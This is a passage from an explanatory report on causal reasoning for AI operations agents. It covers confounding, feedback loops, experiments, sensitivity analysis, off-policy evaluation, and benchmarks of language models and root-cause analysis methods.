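A second experiment avoids that weakness. The researchers turned the audits from one group of servers into rules about which measurements distinguish one fault from another, then tested the rules on a separate group. With the rules and the same extracted evidence, the model got 28 of 78 answers fully correct, up from 11. At least 17 of the original failures therefore happened because the model didn't know what the measurements meant in that system, not because data was missing.

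General advice on how to reason was less useful. The agent's original instructions included a five-step procedure that favored the anomaly with the earliest start. When the agent worked without the rules, removing the whole procedure raised the number of correct answers from 11 to 22, and removing only the preference for the earliest anomaly produced a net gain of eight. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Both are plausible, however, because the benchmark's metrics are a minute apart and a fault can reach other services within seconds, so the first anomaly in the data may be a symptom.

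## Do more data, more experience or stronger models solve the problem?

A company whose agent keeps acting on spurious correlations can collect more records, let the agent gain more experience or switch to a stronger model. More records of the same kind help least. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) explains why by sorting questions about a system into three layers. The first is seeing, such as finding a sprinkler on, and the second is doing, such as turning it on. The third is imagining what would have happened in a particular incident if someone had acted differently.

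Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every system, complete knowledge of one layer leaves questions in the next layer unanswered. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for any system, another could produce exactly the same records and respond differently to some action.

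One of their examples concerns a medical treatment, but it works equally well with restarts. Two systems, A and B, produce the same log, made up of four equally common kinds of incident:

| Share of log | Operators restarted | Service recovered | Result of a restart in A | Result of a restart in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Yes | Yes | Recovers | Recovers |
| 25% | Yes | No | Fails | Fails |
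| 25% | No | Yes | Recovers | Recovers |
| 25% | No | No | Fails | Recovers |

In the logs of systems A and B, half of the restarted services recover, as do half of the rest, so the logs show no association between restarting and recovery. Restarting every service would leave recovery at 50% in system A. It would raise recovery to 75% in system B, because the operators there never restarted the services that needed a restart to recover. More incidents handled by these operators would not help an agent tell A from B.

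As with the failover log, more records can make a misleading figure seem more reliable. In another of their examples, doctors gave a drug to the patients it could help, so survival is 43 percentage points higher among patients who took it than among those who didn't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did.

Two of the same researchers, Ibeling and Icard, proved a related result in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021). They showed that without substantive assumptions, causal inference is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is negligibly small in a topological sense. Neither result rules out causal conclusions from records combined with assumptions. For example, back-door adjustment still works if the causal graph is right.

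### Which added data help

Recording new variables can help. With severity recorded, the effect of failover could be computed, given the causal graph, whereas the log without severity gave only overlapping ranges. But a new variable can also do harm if the agent wrongly adjusts for it, as with the state of the cache after a failover.

Experiments can settle questions that passive logs can't. Suppose three alarms, A, B and C, are each on half the time. B agrees with A 90% of the time, and C agrees with B 90% of the time. These records fit two chains of influence equally well, one from A through B to C and the other from C through B to A. If an engineer switches A on by hand, C will be on 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) if the influence runs from A to C, and 50% of the time if it runs from C to A.

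Records from varied conditions can replace a planned experiment. If a software update changes only the rule that triggers A, and C starts going off more often, then A influences C. This conclusion requires someone to know what the update changed and to be confident that nothing else changed at the same time.

Even unlimited experiments can't answer some questions about single incidents. Suppose a randomized trial finds that 50% of services recover with a restart and 50% recover without one. Restarts may do nothing, or they may rescue half of the services and break the other half. A service that fails after a restart would have failed anyway in the first case, but would have recovered on its own in the second. An agent that writes "the restart fixed it" in its memory is making a claim about a single incident, and an average success rate isn't enough to support it.

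### How acting can confirm a mistake

An agent gathers new data as it acts, but those data may never include the comparison it needs. Suppose 70% of a service's alerts clear within ten minutes if nobody does anything, and a restart raises this to 72%. An agent that restarts the service after every alert records a 72% success rate, but its data don't show that 70% would have cleared anyway. Over 1,000 alerts, it interrupts the service 1,000 times, and only 20 more alerts clear than if it had done nothing.

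More experience gives the agent a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The 95% margin of error around 72% shrinks from about 3 points after 1,000 alerts to 0.3 points after 100,000, but neither margin measures the uncertainty about the effect of restarting. If restarts lowered the rate from 70% to 65%, the agent would record a 65% success rate and might still think it had a good remedy.

The agent's log shows only the outcome of the action it took for each alert. Because the agent always restarts, the log is consistent with waiting clearing anywhere from 0% to 100% of alerts. An agent that always picks the action with the best record will not discover its mistake. If it starts by assuming that waiting clears 50% of alerts, it will keep choosing to restart. If it left 100 randomly chosen alerts alone, about 70 would clear, which would reveal most of the error.

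Some alerts clear unaided because traffic falls. Others clear because of regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. An alert goes off when a reading is unusually high, and unusually high readings are often partly due to chance. If a service's response time averages μ and successive readings have a correlation of ρ, then in a simple linear model the expected reading after x is

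μ + ρ(x − μ)

If response time averages 200 milliseconds, successive readings have a correlation of 0.3, and a reading of 300 milliseconds triggers an alert, the next reading will average 230. Whatever the agent does in response to the alert will seem to have cut response time by 70 milliseconds, even if it had no effect. The worse the reading, the larger the apparent improvement, so an agent that saves its most drastic remedies for the worst alerts will give those remedies the most undeserved credit.

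### When forecasts change outcomes

Experience can also mislead an agent whose forecasts affect what happens. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalized this as performative prediction. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes their idea of performative stability, a point at which predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases once a model with parameters θ is in use, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's error on case z. A model θ* is stable if

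θ* = arg min_θ E_{z ∼ D(θ*)}[ℓ(z; θ)]

Retraining a stable model on data it helped produce gives the same model back, but the model's decisions can still be bad. For example, an agent that uses its own recovery forecasts to decide which incidents get failover can settle on a correct forecast that 30% of severe incidents will recover, although 50% would have recovered with failover.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model's forecasts can be calibrated after deployment and still have the worst average error possible for any model. Forecasts are calibrated when, for example, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Suppose a model gives every service a 50% chance of surviving, and engineers respond in a way that saves half of them. The forecasts are calibrated, but each one is off by 50 points. If a forecast of 100% led the engineers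 to save every service, it would have no error.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the forecast itself as a possible cause of the outcome. On this view, a log that omits the agent's forecasts can be missing a cause of the outcomes it records. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* goes further and rejects the search for stable points, recommending instead that institutions stay continuously involved.

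In predictive policing, forecasts also influence where police look for evidence. Kristian Lum and William Isaac found that the program PredPol marked predominantly Black neighborhoods as crime hotspots. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) explains that arrests there become training data, which leads to more policing of the same neighborhoods.

Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed mathematically why a predictive policing system can keep sending police to the same places regardless of the true crime rate. Crime reports from residents weaken this feedback loop but do not remove it. The paper also shows how to change the system's inputs so that it can learn the true rate.

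An operations agent could create a similar loop. Suppose two services have hidden faults equally often, and each day the agent inspects the one with more recorded faults. If the log starts with two faults for the first service and one for the second, the agent will inspect the first every day. If it finds a fault on one day in five, after 100 days the log will show 22 faults for the first service and one for the second. Counting faults per inspection would help only if the agent sometimes inspected the second service.

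### What an adaptable agent must have learned

A stronger model might work out the causes for itself. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that makes near-optimal decisions after a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The agent need not store that model as a graph, but its decisions contain the same information.

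In their setup, the agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a payoff U. A change may fix a variable at some value or alter it by a rule, such as adding 10. It may also happen only with a certain probability. The agent is told about the change but cannot retrain. Its regret is the gap between the average payoff of the best policy, π*, and that of its own policy, π:

δ = E^π*[U] − E^π[U]

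If regret is zero after every such change, an observer can reconstruct the causal graph of everything that influences the payoff, along with its probabilities. This holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on their state. If regret is small, errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after these changes.

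The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must decide whether to copy a disk's data elsewhere, and copying is worthwhile if the disk has at least a 30% chance of failing. A tester tells the agent that they will break the disk with probability p and otherwise leave it alone. The agent starts copying when p reaches 12.5%. If r is the disk's ordinary chance of failure, then

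p + (1 − p)r = 0.3

so r is 20%. If the switching point moves when the tester heats the room, the agent's decisions imply that temperature affects disk failure. Enough tests of this kind would recover the whole model.

These conditions are demanding because the agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe. The proof also applies only to decisions that do not affect the environment, such as copying a disk or carrying an umbrella, so it does not cover restarts, rollbacks or failovers. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such decisions, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, provides that extension.

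The theorem does not show that any particular agent has a causal model, or that more training will produce one. A high score under familiar conditions is weak evidence of a causal model, because the agent may not have faced any relevant change. The simulated robots that relied on a compass did well until the wind changed. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, so training a larger network on the same passive log does not remove this limit.

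### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that because language models learn mostly from text, they cannot be causal. It suggests that a model answers a causal question correctly when its training text contained the relevant causal facts, which the model repeats. On this view, a model could recite that full disks crash databases, but it could not discover the cause of an unfamiliar failure.

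Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already answered an earlier version of this argument in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Text includes scientific papers and accounts of debugging, which describe what people changed and what happened next. The results are still experimental evidence for a reader who didn't make the changes. A model could learn a general strategy from them, such as changing each variable in turn, noting what responds, and using what it finds to reach a goal.

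Researchers trained an agent to imitate an expert program. The expert set each of five variables, A to E, to see how it affected the others, then used what it found to make one of them as large as possible. D never influenced E in the training examples, but it did in the test. The agent discovered this through its own experiments and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simple rules based on correlations. The agent had to experiment during the test because observation alone was not enough.

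This is consistent with Ortega and colleagues' finding that an expert's records can mislead an imitator. Their expert already knew which box held the prize, so the records showed its choice but not how it had learned the answer. Lampinen's expert began without knowing the causal structure, and the records included every experiment it ran. Incident logs may omit such experiments if engineers restart only servers they already know to be faulty. An agent would learn more from a log of debugging sessions that includes each test and its result.

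Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It had to work out whether color, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. After four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features, it could identify the third when that was the answer, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The problems were small and tidy, and the researchers had selected examples that worked well on similar tasks.

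### Do current agents choose informative experiments?

Strong models can choose useful tests in small problems. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested people and six models with four objects and a machine. Some of the objects could switch the machine on, either individually or only when all of those objects were present, so there were 32 possible explanations. A test that cuts the possible explanations from N to M provides log₂(N/M) bits of information, so going from 32 to 8 provides two bits.

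When all the objects had to be present, GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 games, compared with 34 of 51 people. The other five models each succeeded in between 1 and 15 of 24 games. The paper concludes that models still trail the best human explorers on this rule, but it defines those explorers as the people who made no mistakes, so no model could have been more accurate than they were. Those people did use fewer tests, averaging 8.5 compared with 10.4 in GPT-5's successful games.

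In larger problems, agents can predict well despite poor causal knowledge. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to predict a simulated crystal's frequency and identify what influenced it. Using records alone, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of cases, but its causal graph had an edge score (F1) of only 0.47. When it could also run experiments, the edge score rose to 0.80 while prediction accuracy fell to 80%. Agents used only about half of the experiments available to them, even in failed runs. Adding one step to check the hypothesis against the data raised accuracy on small problems from 48% to 60%.

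A model that can run experiments does not necessarily benefit from them. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's edge score was 36.1% without experiments and 31.7% with them. A conventional statistical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing experiments scored 42.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, about the same as a random graph at 23.6%. Because random guessing scored so high, Deb and colleagues present the results as a calibration of the benchmark.

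Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *Causal Discovery Bench* and traced most errors to how the models designed their experiments. The researchers gave variables random names, charged agents for every observation and experiment, and asked them to find the direct causes of an outcome. An agent could isolate a direct effect by changing one variable while holding the others fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 problems when it was given results from such experiments, and in nine when the experiments had left the other variables free.

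In problems with linear effects, 94.4% of the errors the researchers could trace to a cause arose because the agent had no comparison that isolated the effect. A budget 125 times larger raised the share of fully correct answers from 17% to 78%, mainly because the agent tested more variables. Even then, only 15% of its runs included an experiment that changed one variable while holding the others fixed.

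That standard is stricter than many repairs require. An engineer who wants to know whether restarting a database will fix a web page needs the total effect, including any effect that passes through other services. An experiment that lets those services respond to the restart measures this total effect.

Written instructions also helped. When given a five-step procedure, three models that had never run a controlled experiment averaged between 2.7 and 4.5 per problem. They then found all the direct causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of problems. GPT-6 Astra found them all in every problem without the procedure, although this comparison used only 15 problems.

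Experiments must also be large enough. In the benchmark's standard calculation, detecting a difference δ with 80% probability requires about 16σ²/δ² cases in each of two groups, where σ² is the variance of the outcome. For the restart that raises the clearance rate from 70% to 72%, δ is 0.02 and σ² is about 0.21, so an agent would need roughly 8,200 alerts with a restart and 8,200 without one.

### Repairing an unfamiliar system

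*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on a task closer to an operations agent's job. The models had to repair simulated production systems, such as data centers and greenhouses, each with about 25 controls. They could run 15 experiments before recommending a repair. The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so general knowledge about greenhouses would not reveal which control to change. They also included confounders, selection effects and measurements that could improve without the system improving.

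The table shows how far four of the models got in their first run on 54 systems. A repair counted as working if it recovered at least 90% of the possible improvement.

| Model | Tested a true remedy on its own | Also tested it in the right direction | Tried a working repair | Recommended a working repair | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
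| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

The GPT-6 models usually found a relevant control but often missed the right dose or a necessary second control. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed to test a true remedy by itself or adjusted it in the wrong direction, which the misleading correlations in some systems encouraged. The models nearly always recommended a working repair once they had tried it. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems that had two independent causes or needed different treatment for different subgroups.

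A simple program did almost as well as the best agent. It ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, then tested them within the same limit of 15 experiments. It repaired 51% of the systems, compared with an average of 53% for Astra over three runs and 13% for random choices. Correlations can therefore be useful for choosing what to test, even when they are too unreliable to act on directly.

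The comparison somewhat favors the program because it kept all its data. The agents saw only their latest result and their own notes unless they wrote code to reanalyze the stored data. When Chen and colleagues gave Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol the full history, the share of systems both repaired and explained rose from 41% to 56% for Astra but did not improve for GPT-6.1 Sol.

These results count against the strong form of the parrot objection. Astra could not have reproduced memorized answers, because the researchers randomized the variable names in one benchmark and the causal roles in the other. But the objection still applies to some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored up to 90% on ACED's separate causal questions, which specified the effect or decision to investigate, but it almost never repaired a system when it had to choose what to test. In *Lessons from Luck*, some current models drew no false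 lessons from a chance failure, while others often did.

Other methods do part of the causal inference outside the model. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) attributes language models' difficulty with causal discovery to the way they learn, not to any particular model or dataset. In its method, the model answers simple questions, such as whether one variable changes when someone sets another, and a separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each candidate causal graph. The method outperformed two kinds of additional training by an average of 24%, and its advantage grew with the size of the graph.

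Randomized benchmarks may understate how much a model's existing knowledge helps in real operations, where many failures are familiar and a remembered explanation is often correct. But the same knowledge can mislead the model when a new fault resembles a common one. For example, Claude's explanation of Anthropic's cache failures would have been right if demand had risen.

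## What can be checked from the records before acting?

Before acting, an agent can use a log to examine the causal claim behind a proposed action. The checks below go in order because each depends on choices made in the one before. They can show that a claim is wrong or has no data behind it, but they cannot prove it right. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a statistics textbook, points out that data cannot validate the assumption that the records include every confounder.

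### Stating the action and drawing the graph

"Restarts fix slow checkouts" is too vague to check. A usable version names the action, the alternative, the outcome and the time. If the agent restarts the payment service now instead of waiting, how much more likely is checkout to be working normally in 30 minutes? In symbols, this is

P(normal in 30 minutes | do(restart now)) − P(normal in 30 minutes | do(wait))

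Writing down the comparison between acting and waiting doesn't show which is better, but it may reveal that the log lacks the evidence to decide. If engineers recorded every restart but never a decision to wait, the log contains no evidence about the effect of waiting. The log may also use one word for two actions. For example, "failover" may mean switching to a standby that is already running or to one that must first start up, and these can have quite different effects.

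The next step is to draw the assumed causal graph. Traces show which services call which, and deployment records show which ones share a machine or a database. Failures usually spread from a service to its callers, while extra load spreads from callers to the services they call, so the arrow between two services may need to point in different directions at different times.

A causal graph based on system topology leaves out severity, the engineer on duty and pressure from a large customer. These can all influence both the action and the outcome, so someone has to add them by hand. Timestamps then rule out arrows from later events to earlier ones, if the clocks agree and the measurements are frequent enough. Metrics recorded once a minute cannot be used to order two events ten seconds apart.

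The back-door criterion, applied to a causal graph, determines which variables to adjust for. The agent must not adjust for anything the action influences, such as the state of the cache after a failover. It helps to fix the list of variables before computing the effect, because an agent that tries 20 lists can keep the one that gives the answer it prefers. If two graphs are defensible, the agent can compute the effect under each. When the answers have opposite signs, as they did for the failover table, the records do not justify the action.

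### Looking for comparable cases

The agent then has to check that each group it compares includes both cases where operators took the action and cases where they did not. The failover log passes this check, but some of its estimates are less precise than others. Only 100 severe incidents went without failover, so their 30% recovery rate has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points. With five such incidents, the margin would be about 40 points.

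Adjusting for more variables makes comparable cases harder to find. Ten yes-or-no variables divide the log into 1,024 groups, which leaves fewer than one incident per group on average. A statistical model can fill the gaps by assuming that sparse groups resemble their neighbors, but then part of the answer comes from that assumption.

A common way to find the gaps is to train a model to predict the operators' action from the adjustment variables. Where the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, almost every similar case received the same action. High accuracy in this model is therefore a warning that there may be little to compare. The agent can still draw conclusions about the cases where operators' actions varied, but it should exclude the others. Even the cases it keeps may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

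### Negative controls and placebo tests

A negative control repeats the analysis in a case where the true effect must be zero. If an effect still appears, it must come from something else, such as a confounder.

The control can be an outcome that the action could not have influenced, such as the number of customer complaints in the failover log before the operators acted. Suppose that among severe incidents, customers had made an average of 30 complaints by the time operators failed over, compared with 18 at the same stage of incidents without failover. Since failover cannot cause earlier complaints, the operators must have been responding to something that the severity label does not capture. They apparently failed over in the worse cases, so the 12.5-point estimate is probably too low.

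The control can also be an action that cannot affect the outcome, such as emailing the finance department. If, after the same adjustment, incidents with an email still recover more often than incidents without one, the adjustment did not account for some difference between the two groups. A notice on the public status page would be a poor control because it might lead customers to stop retrying, which would reduce the load.

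A placebo test checks whether an improvement also appears in cases where no action was taken. If an agent believes that restarts cut response time by 70 milliseconds, it can look at past alerts that nobody acted on and measure response time as if a restart had followed each one. If response time also falls by 70 milliseconds in those cases, regression to the mean accounts for the whole improvement.

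The agent can test whether an effect is due to chance by shuffling the failover labels at random within each severity level and recomputing the effect, perhaps 1,000 times. In the failover log, about 95% of the shuffled effects would lie within six or seven points of zero, so an estimate of 12.5 points is unlikely to be a coincidence. Shuffling does not test for confounding, because a hidden cause would produce the same estimate consistently rather than by chance.

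A failed control shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Passing is evidence against a suspected confounder only to the extent that the confounder and the control are linked. For example, if operators failed over more readily when a hardware engineer was on duty, the number of earlier complaints would probably be the same whether or not one was on duty, so the control would not detect the problem.

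### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

When the agent cannot rule out a hidden confounder, it can calculate how strong one would need to be to account for the result. The usual measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023) defines it as the minimum association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away their association, after adjustment for the measured variables. The calculation uses the risk ratio, RR, which is the outcome rate with the action divided by the rate without it. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives the formula as

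E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For failover, the adjusted recovery rates are 72.5% and 60%, so RR is about 1.21 and

E-value = 1.208 + √(1.208 × 0.208) = 1.71

Suppose that failover does nothing and its apparent benefit comes from having an experienced engineer on duty. Among incidents of the same severity, such an engineer would then have to be present at least 1.71 times as often with failover as without, and make recovery at least 1.71 times as likely, if the two links were equally strong. If one link were weaker than 1.71, the other would have to be stronger.

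Even two links of 1.71 may not be enough. If the engineer was present for half of the failovers and 29% of the other incidents, and raised the chance of recovery 1.71 times, the bias would be a factor of

(1 + 0.5 × 0.71) / (1 + 0.29 × 0.71) = 1.12

The corrected ratio would be about 1.08, so failover would still help a little. The effect would disappear at 1.71 only if the engineer were present for every failover and about 58% of the other incidents.

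Accounting for sampling error lowers the E-value. If the mix of minor and severe incidents is treated as fixed, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.10 to 1.32, and the E-value for its lower end is 1.44. E-values this low are common. *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026) gives 1.40 for a mortality ratio of 1.089, and reports E-values because the assumption of no hidden confounding "is not verifiable". The E-value of 1.46 in the study of when to give vasopressin can be interpreted the same way.

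Critics object that the E-value is only the risk ratio on another scale, so it contains no information about which confounders exist. In the failover log, an analyst without the severity column would see recovery rates of 78% without failover and 59% with it, a ratio of 1.32, and would calculate an E-value of 1.97. The false conclusion that failover does harm would then look more robust than the true one that it helps. Severity was a stronger confounder than this E-value requires to explain away the result. Severe incidents were four times as common among the failovers, and recovery was 1.9 to 3 times as likely in minor incidents as in severe ones.

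An E-value has to be compared with the strength of plausible confounders, so no fixed threshold makes it safe. In this log the E-value was 1.71, and one known confounder was much stronger than that. The single number also doesn't show that a confounder strongly linked to the action can cancel the effect even if its link to the outcome is weaker. For example, a condition four times as common among failovers would need to raise the chance of recovery by only 30%.

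The E-value also depends on whether the analyst counts recoveries or non-recoveries. In the same data, the rate of non-recovery is 40% without failover and 27.5% with it, a ratio of 1.45, which gives an E-value of 2.27. The E-value covers only confounding, so a log that omits quickly resolved incidents, or an adjustment for the wrong variable, can mislead an agent even when the E-value is high.

### Testing a whole policy on old records

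An agent may want to change its rule for choosing actions, not just take one action. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from records of an old one. The simplest version gives each logged case a weight:

V(π) = (1/N) Σ_i [π(a_i | s_i) / b(a_i | s_i)] r_i

Here b is the behaviour policy, so b(a_i | s_i) is the probability that operators would take the action they took in case i. The formula gives a case more weight if the new policy π is more likely than the operators to choose that action.

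Consider a policy of always failing over. Operators failed over in 20% of minor incidents, so each of those failovers gets a weight of 5. They failed over in 80% of severe ones, so each of those gets 1.25. The other 500 incidents get zero. The estimate is

(95 × 5 + 200 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 72.5%

which matches back-door adjustment. As in the evaluation of the AI Clinician, the weights correct for the reasons behind past decisions only if the log contains those reasons.

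Uneven weights also reduce how much the data can tell us. In this example, the 500 failovers are about as informative as 320 equally weighted ones. The weights multiply over a sequence of decisions. If operators tossed a coin to choose between two actions at each of ten steps, only one run in 1,024 would match a fixed new policy at every step, and that run would have a weight of 1,024. An estimate from a log of 1,000 runs would depend on about one matching run on average, and the log might contain none.

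Doubly robust estimators reduce the problem by starting from a model's predicted outcomes and using the weighted records only to correct the model's errors. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the outcome model or the operators' action probabilities are right. Neither can correct for a confounder missing from the records. Learning algorithms designed for hidden confounding replace the single estimate with a cautious range.

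Choosing the best of many policies adds another error. Suppose 100 policies are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of two points. The highest estimate will be about five points too high on average, so that policy's performance needs to be estimated again on fresh records. The method also assumes that the new policy does not change the system. If every incident led to a failover, the standby machines might run out of capacity, which could not have happened while operators used them half the time.

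### Treating a fault as an intervention

An agent often has to locate a fault before it can propose an action. Some root cause analysis methods treat the fault as an intervention that has already changed one part of the system, and work backward to identify that part.

CIRCA, published in 2022, builds a graph of metrics from the system's call graph and engineers' knowledge. It then looks for a metric whose relation to its direct causes has changed:

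P_failure(v | causes of v) ≠ P_normal(v | causes of v)

Suppose the cart service's response time is normally 20 milliseconds plus twice the inventory service's. When inventory takes 10 milliseconds, the cart takes 40. During a failure, inventory takes 100 and the cart 220. The cart has slowed by more, but 220 is exactly what its usual relation to inventory predicts, so the cart is behaving normally. Nothing in the graph explains inventory's slowdown, so the fault is in the inventory service.

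Two simpler methods, NSigma and BARO, rank metrics without a graph, by how far each has moved from its normal level relative to its normal variation. In this example, they could rank the cart first if the two services normally vary by similar amounts.

Hidden common causes can produce errors in CIRCA's test. For example, an unrecorded network problem might sometimes slow both the cart and the web page. A slow cart would then usually mean a slow network, which slows the page beyond the delay from the cart. When a bug slows the cart instead, the network is fine, and the page is faster than it usually is when the cart is that slow. The relation between page and cart has changed, although nothing has happened to the page itself.

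*Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RCA-DCM for such cases. It trains two neural models of the system, one on normal data and one on data from the failure. Both models may include hidden common causes. For each variable in turn, the method forces both models to use the same equation for that variable but lets every other equation differ. If no such pair of models can reproduce both datasets, the variable must be a root cause. If a pair can, the result is inconclusive, because the failure can also be explained without a change in that variable's equation.

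### Do causal methods beat simple baselines?

When no causal graph exists, an agent can try to learn one from telemetry. Typical algorithms test whether two metrics remain related once others are held fixed, then use the results to draw arrows from causes to effects. Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, tested nine such algorithms on simulated systems with known graphs. The best score for recovering the arrows was an F1 of 0.54, where 1 is perfect, and with 50 variables no algorithm exceeded 0.38. The algorithms were especially poor at finding an arrow's direction, which distinguishes a cause from a symptom.

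The weak graphs led to poor diagnoses. Pham and colleagues also tested 21 methods for finding root causes against random guessing, on real test systems with injected faults. Most methods that learned a graph and then searched it did little better than guessing. NSigma and BARO each matched or beat CIRCA on 16 of 17 combinations of dataset and fault, given the correct failure time. But the researchers had no call graph, so CIRCA had to use a learned graph.

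Rahman and colleagues later gave CIRCA the true call graph. The table shows how often each method's first choice was correct across 125 failures in each of two small online shops.

| Method | Source of the graph | Sock Shop | Online Boutique |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA-DCM | Generic graph, no real structure | 88% | 78% |
| NSigma | None | 75% | 70% |
| BARO | None | 74% | 62% |
| CIRCA | True call graph | 65% | 52% |
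| RCG | True call graph | 54% | 71% |
| RCD | Learned from telemetry | 38% | 49% |

CIRCA still did worse than both simple methods. RCA-DCM did best, but its lead over NSigma and RCG on Online Boutique was not statistically significant. It also succeeded without the real call graph, so these results are not evidence that a correct graph helps.

Small details of a benchmark can reverse the rankings of root-cause analysis methods. In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) reran 16 methods on public benchmarks, including *RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which was built from 735 failures. RCAEval includes two tables of metrics for each Sock Shop failure. CIRCA beat RCD by 31.5 points on one table and lost by 9.6 on the other. In 50 Online Boutique files, a duplicated column heading made CIRCA return the metrics in their original order without an error message.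 Removing the duplicate raised its accuracy from 43% to 67%, so some published comparisons may understate CIRCA's accuracy.

Simple methods are fragile too. On a second set of failures from the same two shops, BARO's accuracy fell from 74% to 14% for one shop and from 85% to 7% for the other. The new data included disk metrics, and BARO nearly always ranked the database's disk activity first, whatever the fault. A basic detector that flags metrics above a threshold averaged 82% over the three systems in that set, while the best published method, CIRCA, averaged 66%. In PetShop, another benchmark, the best method in every scenario was one of the simple baselines supplied with the data. One of these baselines averaged 64%, compared with 45% for CIRCA. However, two of the four scenarios had only eight cases each, and the difference between the two averages could be due to chance.

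Causal methods have no consistent advantage over simple ones on public benchmarks, possibly because the faulty service usually shows the largest change in those datasets. When Rahman and colleagues simulated failures that grew as they spread, the simple methods found all the root causes in 14% of cases with ten variables. The older causal methods found them all in 28% to 36% of cases, and RCA-DCM in 54%. An agent could use a simple ranking to find suspects, then check whether the causes of each suspect already explain its change.

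A test's result can also depend on the start time given for the failure. When Pham and colleagues set that time one minute late, CIRCA's score for processor faults in Sock Shop fell from 0.97 to 0.19 and NSigma's fell from 0.98 to 0.27, while BARO's barely changed. An agent that relies on such a test should repeat it with slightly different start times.

### When the supplied graph is wrong

A missing arrow tends to produce false root causes. If the graph omits the arrow from inventory to cart, nothing in it explains the cart's slowdown, so the method lists the cart as a root cause along with inventory. An extra arrow tends to hide real faults, because it offers another explanation for a change. If the graph wrongly shows that the login service affects inventory, a slowdown in both may look like a login fault alone. Rahman and colleagues proved that adding arrows never increases the smallest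 number of root causes needed to explain the data, so removing arrows never reduces it.

Another test measured how errors in the causal graph affect RCA-DCM, using 100 simulated failures with six observed variables and strong hidden confounding. With the correct graph, RCA-DCM identified exactly the right causes in 84% to 88% of cases. With 50% more arrows and hidden-cause links added, it still did so in 84%. Deleting half the arrows and links reduced this to 76%, a statistically significant fall, though still better than the best rival's 65%. In this test, leaving out true influences did more harm than including false ones. That agrees with Pearl's point that the strong assumptions lie in the arrows left out, but results from such small graphs may not hold for a system with hundreds of services.

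Even a correct graph may omit the fact needed to identify the cause of an incident. Tacheny (2026) observes in *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* that two incidents can have identical graphs and status fields while technicians' notes point to different causes. One note might mention routine maintenance and the other an upgrade to untested software. A method that reads only the graph must give the same answer for both incidents, so it will be wrong about at least one.

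Language models can read the notes. In Tacheny's nine invented scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7 named the right components and type of cause in all 90 runs. But the same shared database was at fault in every scenario, so always naming that database would have identified the faulty components in eight of the nine, though not the type of cause or the supporting notes, which the test also required.

### Agents that must justify a diagnosis

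Meta has built some of these checks into Diviner, an agent that investigates failures in the company's recommendation and ranking systems (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, *Diviner*, 2026). When an alert arrives, a program finds similar past incidents and gives the agent their symptoms, their causes and the evidence that distinguished one cause from another. The agent may use these to form a hypothesis, but only observations from the current incident can support a conclusion. This rule addresses the risk that an agent with memory will treat a note about an old repair as knowledge about a new failure.

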